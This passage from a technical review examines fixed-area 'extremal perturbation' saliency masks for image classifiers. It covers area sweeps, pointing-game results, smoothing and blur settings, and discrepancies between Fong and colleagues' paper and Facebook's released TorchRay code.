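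Kolek and colleagues compared the methods on 500 random ImageNet photographs, using the network ResNet18 and smooth masks with a target area of 20%. They used two measures:

- The hallucination score counts the edges that appear in the masked image but not in the original, divided by the number of edges in the original.
- The conciseness-preciseness score divides the share of the class probability that survives masking by the share of the image's information that survives. They measured information in three ways.

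The smooth masks had almost no artificial edges, fewer than ShearletX. Pixel masks with no smoothness requirement had a very large number, and one showed a barn that wasn't in the photograph. This supports requiring some form of smoothness. However, ShearletX scored better than the smooth masks on conciseness-preciseness under all three measures of information. Kolek and colleagues report consistent results for other classifiers and for target areas of 5% and 10%.

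The harp example is more convincing evidence than the scores. The conciseness-preciseness score penalises a fixed-area mask both for filling its whole target area and for lacking fine detail, and a smaller target only reduces the first effect. The ShearletX objective is also close to what the score measures, since it rewards class probability and penalises both the number of shearlets kept and the brightness left in the picture.

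ShearletX weights those two penalties by $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, so it gains detail by reintroducing the kind of trade-off that fixed-area masks were meant to avoid. It also takes about five times as long. By contrast, the contours of Karimzadeh and colleagues allow even less fine detail.

### Experiments that vary the smoothing

Fong and colleagues report no comparison of different radii or grid steps. Other users of the method tend to keep the defaults. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (2022) lists a step of 7 and a radius of 21 among its final settings after tuning.

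*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes iGOS++, a successor to the 2017 method that produces a different family of masks. It searches for a mask using gradients collected at several levels of perturbation. Mask resolution hardly affected its Insertion score, which was 73% with a 7×7 grid and 72% with both 28×28 and 224×224 grids.

On chest X-rays, iGOS++ showed that a network trained to detect COVID-19 sometimes relied on characters printed on the image. High-resolution masks helped to locate such problems, whereas GradCAM, a method that produces coarse heat maps, highlighted only the chest area. A disc 46 pixels wide might well cover a printed letter, but it would also cover whatever was next to it, and a viewer could easily mistake nearby tissue for the evidence.

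*Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a sweep of the smoothing itself. It applied fixed-area masks to 16-frame video clips, using the same 7-pixel grid and the smooth-maximum kernel. The frames were 112×112 pixels, so a single disc covered 13% of a frame if the radius was also kept at 21 pixels. The target areas were 5% to 20% of the whole clip, and the search could divide this area unevenly among the frames.

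In Li and colleagues' work on video, each frame's mask was initially smooth, but some frames got large regions and others almost nothing. They therefore added a term that favours regions continuing from one frame to the next. This term averages the masks over a small ellipsoid in space and time, then applies the area loss to the result. They tested ellipsoids lasting 5, 8, 11 and 14 frames, and also tested leaving the term out.

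They scored the masks by Insertion on three video collections with two networks, revealing each clip in square patches or irregular segments, for 12 comparisons in all. A length of 8 frames was best or tied for best in 10 of them. For one network on a collection of human actions, revealed in patches, the score was 0.761 without the term for smoothing over time and 0.802, 0.805, 0.800 and 0.784 with the four lengths, so having some smoothing mattered more than its exact length. For the other network on the same videos, scores ranged only from 0.566 to 0.575.

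These results concern smoothing over time, so they don't show how a different radius would change a mask for a photograph. With the new term, Li and colleagues went back to a weighted smoothness penalty for the time dimension. They kept its weight small for the first few iterations, then raised it to about the level of the weight on the area loss.

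## What does trying several areas show, and which area is reported?

A fixed-area search needs a target area, and nobody can tell from a photograph whether 10% of it is too little or too much. Fong and colleagues therefore run the search at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image and plot the scores against area. Their reported explanation is the smallest of the six masks that scores at least as high as the original photograph. For a benchmark that needs a heat map, they add up masks made at different areas from these six.

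This sweep is optional in Facebook's released program, which accepts a list of areas and searches them all together. The default list contains only 10%, so users who don't change it get a mask of that area whatever the object's size.

### How the score changes with area

Fong and colleagues' main example is a porcupine photograph that scores higher when about 15% of it is preserved than when all of it is. Presumably something in the rest of the picture lowered the score, but they did not check what.

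The 15% figure probably comes from the line between two plotted results, because Fong and colleagues mark only 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% on the area axis in the conference version of the paper. The curve seems to cross the original score between the 10% and 20% masks, so keeping about a fifth of this porcupine photograph is enough to preserve the score. They also plot the score after blurring the region and keeping everything else. When the blurred region covers about 20% of the photograph, the score is roughly as low as when the whole photograph is blurred.

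Trying several areas shows which parts the mask keeps when its area is small. At 5%, the mask for a banjo keeps the fret board and the mask for an elephant keeps a tusk. Fong and colleagues call these the most discriminative parts, and describe the 20% masks as showing what the network considers complete. In a photograph of several impalas, larger masks include more of the animals and the score keeps rising.

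A bar next to each mask gives its score. In the main paper the bar is the score divided by the original photograph's score, which has the problem that raw scores have no natural zero. The supplement by Fong and colleagues has a better formula:

$$v = \frac{\Phi(m_a\otimes x)-\Phi_{\min}}{\Phi(x)-\Phi_{\min}},$$

where $\Phi_{\min}$ is the score of the fully blurred photograph. A value of 0 means that the mask does no better than blurring everything, and 1 means that it does as well as the original. Doubling all the raw scores, or adding a constant to them, leaves $v$ unchanged. It does depend on the blur, because a weak blur leaves more evidence in place and raises $\Phi_{\min}$. (The bars stop at 1.25, so they don't show how far a region outscores the photograph. The supplement prints this cap as a maximum where it needs a minimum, which would put every bar at 1.25 or above.)

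Fong and colleagues write that growing the area reveals the image "in order of decreasing importance". That would be right if each mask contained the smaller ones, but nothing makes it do so. Facebook's program gives each area its own parameter mask and has no term that links them. Suppose a photograph shows a flautist, and that the hands and the two halves of the flute each cover 5% of it:

| Region kept | Area | Score |
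|---|---|---|
| Hands | 5% | 6 |
| One half of the flute | 5% | 3 |
| Hands and one half of the flute | 10% | 8 |
| Both halves of the flute | 10% | 12 |

The best 5% mask keeps the hands, and the best 10% mask keeps the flute and drops the hands. Both results are correct for their area, but they don't rank the hands and the flute by importance. A smaller mask can also extend outside a larger one because one of the searches got stuck on a worse region.

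A mask can neatly cover an object even when the network's class scores are meaningless. Fong and colleagues replaced VGG16's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the 5%, 10% and 20% masks for three photographs. The masks started to look random only when the randomisation reached the later convolutional layers, after the class scores had already become meaningless. They explain in the supplement that a randomised output still responds to a random mixture of object features from the layers below. It can therefore produce a sensible-looking mask at every area in the sweep.

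### The smallest area that is enough

To choose one mask, Fong and colleagues set a threshold $\Phi_0$ and take the smallest area whose mask reaches it:

$$a^* = \min\{a : \Phi(m_a\otimes x)\ge\Phi_0\}.$$

They call $m_{a^*}$ the extremal perturbation, but the paper's introduction and the released program use the term for the best mask of any given area. Sarpong and Commey confuse the two ideas when they describe the goal as "the smallest mask of area a", since all masks of area $a$ are the same size. The search finds the best mask at each area, and only the comparison between areas involves finding a smallest one.

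The definition allows the threshold to be a fraction of the original score, $\Phi_0=\tau\,\Phi(x)$, but the experiments use the whole score, $\Phi_0=\Phi(x)$. This is a good choice because any increasing transformation of the score then preserves the comparison with the threshold, so $a^*$ stays the same. With a fractional threshold, $a^*$ can change. If the original raw score is 20 and $\tau=0.9$, a mask may lower the score by up to 2. Adding 10 to every class's raw score changes no probability, but it raises the original score to 30 and the allowed drop to 3. If the original score is −2, a threshold of half the score is −1, which is higher than the original.

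The fraction $\tau$ can change $a^*$ a great deal. In the invented scores used earlier to compare penalties with fixed areas, the best masks at 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% scored 2, 3, 9, 11 and 12. If the original photograph also scores 12, then $a^*$ is 80% at $\tau=1$, 40% at $\tau=0.9$ and 20% at $\tau=0.75$. A small increase in the threshold raises $a^*$ by $1/F'(a^*)$ times that increase, so $a^*$ is least stable where the curve is flat. Fong and colleagues don't report how $a^*$ changes with the threshold on real photographs.

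The threshold used to find $a^*$ is the network's score for the photograph's ImageNet label, which may not be the class the network chose. If VGG16 mistakes a cab for a racing car, the threshold is still its score for "cab". A small region may easily reach that score, and the resulting mask would look like a compact explanation of a classification the network didn't make.

The reported areas vary widely. Among 58 of the photographs in the supplement's comparison with the 2017 masks, $a^*$ is 5% for three, 10% for 17, 20% for 27, 40% for nine, 60% for one and 80% for one. It is 20% for one photograph of a vulture and 80% for another. In theory $a^*$ always exists, because keeping 100% of the photograph reproduces its score exactly, but a sweep that stops at 80% might not find it.

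### Is nothing smaller enough?

Fong and colleagues claim more for $m_{a^*}$ than that it preserves the score. They write that no smaller mask does as well:

$$\|m\|_1 < \|m_{a^*}\|_1 \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi(m\otimes x) < \Phi_0 \quad\text{for all } m.$$

On this view, a single mask describes a whole family of edits, because it implies that every smaller region misses the threshold. If the best mask at each smaller area misses the threshold, so does every other mask of that area. But this argument depends on three conditions that the actual procedure doesn't meet.

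The formula covers all masks, including jagged ones that the search excludes. A jagged mask can raise a class score by drawing a pattern, as Zhang and McMillan showed on a completely black picture, so some jagged mask smaller than $a^*$ very likely reaches the threshold. Restricting the claim to smooth masks fixes this but weakens the claim, because the smoothing kernel rules out very small regions at full strength. If a traffic light filling 1% of the picture is enough on its own to reach the threshold, the search can't report a mask of that size.

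The argument also depends on finding the best mask at every area, which a local search may fail to do. If a 10% mask that passes the threshold exists but the search misses it, and the search then finds a passing mask at 20%, the sweep reports 20%. Such failures can only make $a^*$ too large, because each reported mask has passed the threshold when the classifier was run on the masked photograph. The sweep therefore gives direct evidence that the reported region is enough, but much weaker evidence that no smaller region would be.

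Finally, the six areas leave wide gaps. A reported $a^*$ of 20% means that the 10% mask failed and the 20% mask passed, with no area tested in between. Fong and colleagues read the porcupine's curve as showing that about 15% is enough, but the first area in the sweep that passes is 20%, a third larger. The supplement reports 20% for both of its porcupine photographs. Testing 15% and then halving the remaining gap twice more would locate the crossing to within 1.25 percentage points, provided the score crosses the threshold only once between 10% and 20%.

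More accurately, $a^*$ is the smallest area *on the list* at which this search found a smooth mask that preserves the score. This claim is still useful, and it doesn't assume that the optimiser finds such a mask whenever one exists.

### Does the score rise steadily with area?

If hiding evidence only ever lowers the score, larger masks should score at least as high as smaller ones. Fong and colleagues tested whether

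$$a_1\le a_2 \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi(m_{a_1}\otimes x)\le\Phi(m_{a_2}\otimes x)$$

for all areas below $a^*$, and found that it holds for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images. They conclude that the network mostly integrates evidence monotonically.

For many photographs, though, there may have been nothing to test. They don't list the areas used for this test. If they used the same six, a photograph with $a^*=5\%$ has no area below $a^*$, and one with $a^*=10\%$ has only the 5% mask, which can't be compared with anything. Both pass automatically. The supplement's pictures of area growth, which cover the first 50 validation photographs, suggest how common this is. For 44 of them, the areas are:

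| $a^*$ | Photographs | Areas below $a^*$ | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | none | 0 |
| 10% | 13 | 5% | 0 |
| 20% | 22 | 5%, 10% | 1 |
| 40% | 5 | 5%, 10%, 20% | 3 |
| 80% | 1 | 5% to 60% | 10 |

So 16 of the 44, or 36%, would pass automatically. Among the 58 photographs counted earlier, which overlap heavily with these, the share is 34%. Half of the 44 involve a single comparison, between the 5% and 10% masks.

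This makes the test easier than it looks, but the result is still informative. If 36% of all images pass automatically, the 1.55% that fail must come from the other 64%, where the failure rate is about 2.4%. A network whose scores were in random order would pass all of the 5% and 10% cases, half of the 20% cases and a sixth of the 40% cases, or about 63% in total. The observed 98.45% is far above that, and it is also mild evidence that the searches work, because a 10% search that got badly stuck would often score below the 5% mask.

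The restriction to areas below $a^*$ is the more serious limit. A mask of 100% leaves the photograph untouched and scores exactly $\Phi(x)$. If $m_{a^*}$ scores more than $\Phi(x)$, the score must fall somewhere between $a^*$ and 100%, so the inequality fails for that pair of areas. An exact tie between two raw scores is very unlikely, so practically every photograph with $a^*$ below 100% violates the inequality over the full range, including all 58 photographs above. The 98.45% therefore applies only to the score's rise to its original value, and doesn't support the broader hypothesis that hiding parts of a picture can only lower the score, which the porcupine already contradicts.

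Karimzadeh and colleagues also vary the target area of their contours, and use the curve of area against faithfulness to check that the masks are in meaningful places. A rising curve is rather weak evidence of this, since keeping more of a picture usually preserves more of the network's response even if the region is badly placed.

### Adding the masks into a heat map

The pointing game checks only a map's strongest point, so it doesn't suit a fixed-area mask, which is nearly binary and has the value 1 over a whole region. Fong and colleagues get a single strongest point by adding up masks of four areas and blurring the sum. The areas are 2.5%, 5%, 10% and 20% for PASCAL, and 1.8%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% for COCO. The blur is Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 9% of the image's shorter side, or about 20 pixels for a 224×224 image.

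Summing the masks requires neither a threshold $\Phi_0$ nor the choice of a single area. If the masks nest, the sum is 4 in the innermost region and falls by one at each larger outline, which gives a sensible ranking. But if the smallest mask lies on its own and the other three overlap elsewhere, their overlap ranks higher, with a sum of 3 against 1.

The blur shifts the balance further towards the larger masks. Treat each mask as a hard-edged disc in a square picture. After blurring, its value at the centre is $1-e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $r$ is the radius of the disc and $\sigma$ the width of the blur:

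| Area of mask | 1.8% | 2.5% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height at the centre after the blur | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.98 |

The 20% mask therefore adds two and a half times as much to the peak as the 2.5% mask, although the smallest mask marks the most discriminative part. This weighting may well help in the pointing game, where any point on the object counts, but it makes the map less informative about what most affected the network's output.

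*There and Back Again* (2020), which uses Facebook's library to run the same benchmark, gives the rules. The program makes a map for each class present in a photograph and records a hit if the map's strongest point lies on an object of that class or within 15 pixels of one. It then computes the accuracy for each class and averages over the classes. A photograph belongs to the difficult subset for a class if objects of that class cover less than 25% of it and at least one other class is present.

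Fong and colleagues tested on 4,952 photographs from PASCAL and about 50,000 from COCO. The table gives percentages for all images, with those for the difficult subset in brackets. RISE averages many random masks, weighting each by the score it produces, and needs no gradients. "Centre" always points at the middle of the picture.

| Method | PASCAL, VGG16 | COCO, VGG16 | PASCAL, ResNet50 | COCO, ResNet50 |
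|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 69.6 (42.4) | 27.8 (19.5) | 69.6 (42.4) | 27.8 (19.5) |
| Gradient | 76.3 (56.9) | 37.7 (31.4) | 72.3 (56.8) | 35.0 (29.4) |
| Deconvolution | 67.5 (44.2) | 30.7 (23.0) | 68.6 (44.7) | 30.0 (21.9) |
| Guided backprop | 75.9 (53.0) | 39.1 (31.4) | 77.2 (59.4) | 42.1 (35.3) |
| Excitation backprop | 77.1 (56.6) | 39.8 (32.8) | 84.4 (70.8) | 49.6 (43.9) |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 79.9 (66.5) | 49.7 (44.3) | 90.7 (82.1) | 58.5 (53.6) |
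| RISE | 86.9 (75.1) | 50.8 (45.3) | 86.4 (78.8) | 54.7 (50.0) |
| GradCAM | 86.6 (74.0) | 54.2 (49.0) | 90.4 (82.3) | 57.3 (52.3) |
| Fixed-area masks | 88.0 (76.1) | 51.5 (45.9) | 88.9 (78.7) | 56.5 (51.5) |

The fixed-area masks rank first on PASCAL with VGG16, second on COCO with VGG16 and third in both ResNet50 columns. Fong and colleagues call them "competitive", which is fair. They also say the 2017 masks were not competitive on this benchmark, although the published results for those masks used GoogLeNet. The new masks take a lot of computation for what they achieve here. Four areas at 1,600 iterations each require 6,400 evaluations of a masked image for every class in a photograph. *There and Back Again* describes a method that needs only one forward and one backward pass. It multiplies gradients by activations and combines several layers, with reported scores of 86.9% on PASCAL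 with VGG16 and 91.2% with ResNet50.

The scores above are averages over three runs with the preservation objective. The conference version used the hybrid objective and scored 88.7% with VGG16 and 86.3% with ResNet50 on all PASCAL images, and 53.4% and 55.7% on all COCO images. On PASCAL with ResNet50, the two versions differ by 2.6 points on all images and 5.3 on the difficult subset. Both use the same areas and blur, so the choice of objective may affect the score by more than the 1.1 points that separate the masks from RISE on PASCAL with VGG16.

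Elliott, Law and Russell (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*, reran the PASCAL test with VGG16 and got the same 88.0% for fixed-area masks, with 77.3% on the difficult subset. Then they enlarged every photograph by half. Every other method they could rerun improved. GradCAM rose from 86.6% to 89.1% and the plain gradient from 76.3% to 84.6%. The fixed-area masks fell to 86.4%, and to 71.0% on the difficult subset, dropping from first place to fifth among the ten methods with a result.

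A likely cause is the smoothing radius. The program sets it in pixels, so when an image is made 1.5 times as wide and tall, each smoothing disc covers less than half as much of it as before. The masks can then follow finer detail, and perhaps more of the patterns that smoothing is meant to prevent. Elliott and colleagues did not test this, and larger images may also need more iterations. Whatever the cause, the ranking on PASCAL depends on image size.

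Fong and colleagues report no results for other blur widths or for swapped area lists. The *Supplementary Material* (2021) to Elliott and colleagues' paper gives some idea of the blur's effect, though for a different kind of map. Limiting the blur to at most 25 pixels lowered their main method's score on PASCAL by only 0.3 points, but lowered a simpler version's score by 2.4 points, and by 4 on the difficult subset. They also warn that a wide blur favours the centre of the picture if it treats everything beyond the edge as zero. Facebook's program similarly pads its final blur with a constant. Pointing at the centre already scores 69.6% on PASCAL, so a slight bias towards the centre is unlikely to lower scores there and may raise them.

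Similarly, choosing a list of smaller mask areas for COCO requires knowing that its objects are smaller. Using that knowledge is reasonable when the aim is to find objects, but an explanation is supposed to show how large a region the network relies on, and choosing the list this way means partly assuming that size in advance.

Even a perfect pointing-game score would be weak evidence that the masks are the right size, because, as *CAMERAS* (2021) points out, the game uses only the strongest point and ignores how precise the rest of the map is. A 5% mask and a 40% mask with the same centre can score identically. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) adds that the misses may be the most informative cases, because they can show that the classifier relies on the background. It still finds the game useful for comparing settings of one method, a comparison that Fong and colleagues left out.

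Elliott and colleagues also ran the localisation test, where size does matter because the program compares boxes. On 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with the network VGG19, the fixed-area masks had an error of 52% at their best threshold, the worst of the 13 methods. The others ranged from 41% to 48%. They used the parameters provided with each method's program. If that meant Facebook's default of a single 10% mask, it would explain the result, because a box around a compact 10% region can't overlap enough with an object that fills half the photograph.

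## Which choices remain once the area is fixed?

The 2019 paper has two abstracts that make different claims. In the preprint and the conference PDF, Fong and colleagues write that their area constraint and smooth masks "remove all tunable hyper-parameters from the optimization problem". (A hyper-parameter is a setting chosen before the search begins.) On the conference's web page, they claim only to remove "all tunable weighing factors". They probably wrote the web abstract first and strengthened the claim later, because the web abstract also mentions a result missing from the paper, a correlation between how consistently a class relies on the same channel and how accurately the network recognises that class.

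The weaker wording is closer to the truth. The fixed-area problem is to find

$$m_a = \operatorname*{argmax}_{m\in\mathcal{M},\ \|m\|_1 = a|\Omega|} \Phi(m\otimes x),$$

and the two penalty weights are indeed gone. But Fong and colleagues also call the resulting mask "a function of the chosen area a only", which overlooks three other choices in the same line. The set $\mathcal{M}$ depends on the radius of the smoothing discs. The operation $\otimes$ depends on how the program perturbs a pixel, and how strongly. $\Phi$ depends on which output the researcher wants to explain. Solving the problem on a computer then takes several more settings, including a new weight on the area loss.

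A mask can reasonably depend on some of these choices. The disc radius and blur strength have a meaning in the image, so the mask should respond to them. The learning rate has no such meaning, so a mask that changes with it is partly a product of the optimiser. Switching from preservation to deletion changes the question, so the two masks can differ and both be right.

### The paper's settings and the program's

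Fong and Vedaldi, in *TorchRay*, explain that they first developed this software library to support the 2019 paper, and that it provides code for reproducing published results. The mask search that Facebook released is part of the library. Its settings are not the paper's:

| Setting | Paper | Released program |
|---|---|---|
| Target areas | 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% | 10% unless the user lists others |
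| Iterations | 1,600 | 800 |
| Area-loss weight | 300, then 600, then 1,200 | 300, growing by 0.35% a step to about 4,900 |
| Area loss | sum over pixels | average over pixels |
| Learning rate | not stated for image masks | 0.01 |
| Strongest blur | not stated | 20 pixels |
| Disc radius | not stated in pixels | 21 pixels |
| Kernel | misprinted formula | a different formula |
| Temperature | $1/T\approx 20$ | $1/T=20$ |
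| Starting mask | all ones (one half in a supplement caption) | all ones |
| Mirroring the image | not mentioned | every other step |

One of these differences is probably only on paper. Suppose the program did add up the area loss over pixels, as the formula does. At the start all 1,024 cells of the parameter mask are at 1, and with a 10% target about 90% of the 50,176 pixels should be at 0. That makes about 44 such pixels per cell, so the derivative for each cell is about $2\times300\times44\approx26{,}000$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step would lower every cell by about 260, when a cell can only fall from 1 to 0. With an average, the first step lowers each cell by about 0.005, which is sensible. So the paper's experiments almost certainly averaged too, unless they used a vastly smaller learning rate. (For the channel masks, Fong and colleagues do state a learning rate, and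 it is 0.01.)

The other differences between the paper and the released program are harder to dismiss. Because of them, anyone who makes a mask with the program and cites the paper for its settings reports the wrong settings for their search.

### The strength of the blur

A mask shows which pixels need to stay sharp, so it depends on what the program does to the rest. The strongest blur in Facebook's program has a standard deviation of 20 pixels, twice the 2017 value. A user can't change this through the main function, which lets them choose between blurring and fading to black but has no argument for blur strength. They would have to edit the program. (Fading to black may not give black either. The program multiplies the input by zero, and if the picture has already gone through the usual preprocessing, which subtracts the average colour, zero is a mid-grey.)

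A weak blur leaves evidence in place outside the mask, so a smaller region should be enough to reach the original score. Blurred pixels also take colour from their surroundings. With a 20-pixel blur, a pixel 20 pixels outside a long straight edge gets about 16% of its colour from the other side, so the network receives a faint smear of the flute well beyond the mask.

Bansal and colleagues found that the blur radius affected the 2017 masks, which had no fixed area. Fong and colleagues report no such test for the fixed-area masks.

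The program sets the blur in pixels, so the blur also gets weaker relative to the objects when the image gets larger. When Elliott and colleagues enlarged every photograph by half, the fixed-area masks lost their lead. One likely cause is that the smoothing discs became smaller relative to the objects, but so did the blur, by the same proportion, and the test can't separate the two.

### A 10% mask that covers 13.5% of the picture

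When the area is set to 10%, the released program usually produces a mask that covers more than 10% of the photograph. Area is supposed to be the one setting that needs no interpretation, because anyone can check how much of a photograph a mask covers.

The program applies the area loss to the full 260×260 mask, including the margin around a 224×224 picture, and then crops the margin off. Fong and colleagues explain in an appendix that the margin avoids border effects. A 10% target therefore means

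$$0.10\times 260^2 = 6{,}760 \text{ pixels},$$

and if they all lie inside the picture, they cover $6{,}760/224^2 \approx 13.5\%$ of it. The same factor of 1.35 applies to every target:

| Requested area | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the picture, if the region lies inside it | 6.7% | 13.5% | 26.9% | 53.9% | 80.8% | 107.8% |

The last figure is impossible. An 80% target lets the mask keep practically the whole picture and spill into the margin. One photograph in the supplement, of a vulture, had a smallest sufficient area of 80%. If the paper's experiments measured area this way, the reported explanation for that photograph may be the entire photograph, which reaches its own score more or less by definition. Fong and colleagues don't specify whether their area loss used the cropped or uncropped mask.

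The factor depends on where the region lies. A region's edge takes about 12 pixels to fade to one half, so a region that is completely sharp up to the border of the picture has to extend that far into the margin. If it runs along 100 pixels of the border, it uses about 1,200 pixels of its allowance in the margin and covers 11% of the picture instead of 13.5%. So two "10%" masks, one for a flute in the middle and one for a flute at the side, differ in visible size.

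Changing the image size or the disc radius changes the margin, and the visible area with it:

| Picture | Disc radius | Mask before cropping | Share covered by a "10%" mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112×112 | 21 | 148×148 | 17.5% |
| 224×224 | 10.5 | 232×232 | 10.7% |
| 224×224 | 21 | 260×260 | 13.5% |
| 224×224 | 42 | 302×302 | 18.2% |
| 448×448 | 21 | 484×484 | 11.7% |

In theory, a stricter smoothness requirement can't change the size of a fixed-area mask, which was one of the method's advantages over using two penalty weights. But in the rows for the 224×224 picture, doubling the radius in the released program makes the region cover about a third more of the picture. Comparing radii with the target left at 10% would therefore mix the effects of smoothness and area.

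This is easy to miss, because the program's diagnostic plots also compute the area from the uncropped mask, so they would show 0.10. In its documentation, Facebook promises only "approximately the specified area", which most readers would take to mean a small numerical error. The program returns the cropped mask, so a user can find the true area by averaging its values. To get 10% of a 224×224 picture, a user would need to request about 7.4%.

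This is a bug, or at least an undocumented convention, and measuring the cropped mask would correct it. It doesn't undermine the idea of fixing the area, but the areas people have published with this program are probably too low, by different amounts.

### Settings that should affect only the search

The learning rate, the number of steps and the area-loss weight would hardly matter if the search always found the best mask. Fong and colleagues argue this only for the weight, by comparing it to a logarithmic barrier, and they don't test the claim.

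The number of iterations looks like the most harmless setting of all, since running a search for longer should only bring it closer to the answer. But Facebook's program multiplies the area-loss weight by 1.0035 after every step, however long the run:

| Iterations | 100 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final area-loss weight | about 425 | about 1,200 | about 4,900 | about 80,000 |

Raising the iterations to 1,600 to match the paper therefore makes the final weight nearly 70 times the paper's. But 100 steps are too few. By a rough calculation that leaves out the score, the cells outside the region would still have values of about 0.5, so the background would be only half masked.

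Even with its default settings, the program gives the area loss more than twice as much weight relative to the score as the paper does, assuming that both average this loss over pixels. The mean weight is about 1,650 over the program's run and 700 over the paper's.

This matters for one of the main arguments for fixed-area masks, that they don't change when the scores double. That is true of the formula, but in the program, doubling the scores has the same effect as halving the area-loss weight and doubling the learning rate. The masks are therefore sure to stay the same only if neither setting matters. Take the earlier example of two cells with room for one, where cell A starts at 0.5 and can add 10 to the score, and cell B starts at 0.4 and can add 30. With a starting weight of 15, A rises at a rate of 25 and B at 18, so A stays ahead and the final mask keeps it once the weight grows. If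 the network's scores double, A rises at 35 and B at 48. B overtakes A when both are near 0.77, and the final mask keeps B. Using a probability as the score has the opposite effect, because a probability changes much less than a raw score, so the area loss dominates from the start.

It is an open question how often this happens with photographs, but it would be easy to check by doubling the raw scores and running the search again.

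The step size also depends on dampening, a setting that Fong and colleagues' paper doesn't mention. The paper reports a momentum of 0.9, so each step carries over most of the previous one. The program combines this with a dampening of 0.9, which cuts each new gradient to a tenth and makes the step an average of recent gradients. Without dampening, the carried-over gradients add up to ten times that average. Someone who rebuilt the method from the paper and borrowed the learning rate of 0.01 from the channel experiment would take steps ten times as large as the program's.

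### The temperature and the starting mask

The paper and the program both start from a mask of all ones, which leaves the photograph sharp, but a figure caption in the supplement describes a mask that starts at one half. The difference could matter because the first gradients depend on the first image the network receives. Starting at one half blurs that image by about 10 pixels, and the network may no longer recognise the flute in it.

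In Facebook's program, starting the mask at all ones works only because of the smooth maximum. The program prepares eight copies of the picture, from sharp to very blurred, and mixes the two copies nearest to the mask value. When the mask is exactly 1, both of these are the sharp copy, so the program computes a derivative of zero for the score. With a hard maximum, every pixel would start at exactly 1, and only the area loss, which doesn't depend on where the flute is, would influence the first step.

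The smooth maximum holds the starting mask at about 0.985, which gives the score a usable derivative but leaves "kept" pixels slightly blurred. At 0.985, a pixel is a mixture of about 90% of the sharp copy and 10% of a copy with a blur of 2.9 pixels, and the effect on the picture is faint. Fong and colleagues plot a smoothed example mask at $T=1/30$, $1/3$ and $3$, but they don't compare finished explanations at different temperatures.

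The released search uses no randomness. The starting mask is always the same, and the code flips the image horizontally on every second step, although the documentation describes the flip as random. Masks should therefore be repeatable, apart from tiny rounding differences on graphics cards. There is also no seed to vary in the way Bansal and colleagues did for the 2017 method. A single fixed start can hide the kind of instability they found, because if a photograph has two equally good 10% regions, the program will return the same one every time.

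Facebook's *Benchmarking* reports pointing-game scores for fixed-area masks as averages over three runs but gives no figure for how much the runs differed. If those runs used the released search, they would have been nearly identical, so their average would not show the effect of the starting point.

Karimzadeh and colleagues tested whether their contour search depends on its starting position, a kind of test that is missing here. They started the search from nine positions spread across the image, and it reached the same object every time with small differences in outline. They also noted that a contour starting further from the object converges more slowly and gets stuck more easily. The equivalent test for fixed-area masks would start from nine different discs, or from random masks, and compare the results at the same area.

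(The flips have a side effect. Since the network receives the mirror image half the time, the search looks for a region that works for both the photograph and its reflection. For a flute this hardly matters. For printed letters, such as the characters on the chest X-rays in the iGOS++ study, it could.)

### Preserve, delete or both

Fixing the area still leaves a choice between the preservation, deletion and hybrid objectives. It may make that choice more important, because in an image with two flutes, a deletion mask that can cover only one will probably fail.

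Pointing-game scores changed by up to 2.6 points when Fong and colleagues switched from the hybrid objective in the conference version to preservation in the preprint. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the objective's effect, but the preprint also averages over three runs, and the mask code may have changed between versions. The plain gradient has the same scores in both tables, so the test itself probably didn't change much. The objective is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of the change.

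Switching objectives also changes the weight of the area loss relative to the scores. The hybrid objective uses the scores of both the kept region and its complement, so their combined gradient can be about twice as large, while the area-loss weight still starts at 300. Differences between masks made with different objectives may therefore be partly due to this change in relative weight.

### The score alone or the lead over the next class

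Facebook's program offers another choice that the paper doesn't discuss. By default it maximises the raw score of the target class. Its "contrastive reward" instead maximises the target's lead over its strongest rival,

$$\Phi_c(m\otimes x) - \max_{c'\neq c}\Phi_{c'}(m\otimes x).$$

These can favour different masks of the same area. Here are two invented ones for the flute photograph:

| Region kept | Flute score | Oboe score | Lead |
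|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the instrument | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| Player's mouth and the end of the flute | 10 | 4 | 6 |

The default selects the first mask because its flute score is higher, even though its oboe score is almost as high. The contrastive reward selects the second. If these were the only two classes, the probability of "flute" would be 0.73 for the first mask and 0.998 for the second. The default is better for locating the evidence the network uses for "flute", and the contrastive reward is better for understanding why it predicted "flute" over "oboe".

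One clear advantage of the contrastive reward is that the lead has a natural zero, since it is positive exactly when the target is the network's top answer. A raw score has no such zero, so a threshold such as 90% of the original score is hard to interpret. The smallest area with a positive lead is the smallest at which the search found a region that keeps the classification the same. Such a region seems closer to what most people want from an explanation than one that matches the original raw score. Matching that score may take far more of the picture than the classification needs, or may not preserve the classification if a rival's score rises too.

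Facebook's code uses the plain score by default, but the usage example in the documentation imports the contrastive reward. Readers who follow the example may therefore be explaining something different than they would with the function's defaults. The paper does not compare the two rewards.

### The random-weights check used a different objective

An explanation of a network should change when someone destroys what the network has learned, but some backpropagation-based methods give the same map regardless of the weights.

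Fong and colleagues randomised VGG16 cumulatively from the output backwards, but they also ran a version of the test in which they randomised one layer at a time and left the others trained. In the single-layer version, the masks look random at around the first of the three final fully connected layers, or the start of the last group of convolutional layers. In both versions, they drew the new weights from the distribution they had used to initialise the network before training.

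Fong and colleagues conclude that their masks, unlike those of other backpropagation-based methods, change significantly when the network's weights change. But they tested this with the hybrid objective, while most of the paper uses preservation. A hybrid mask has to lower the score of everything outside it as well as preserve the score inside it, so it may respond differently to a change in the weights. Preservation masks would probably change too, since the same network supplies the gradients, but the paper doesn't show this.

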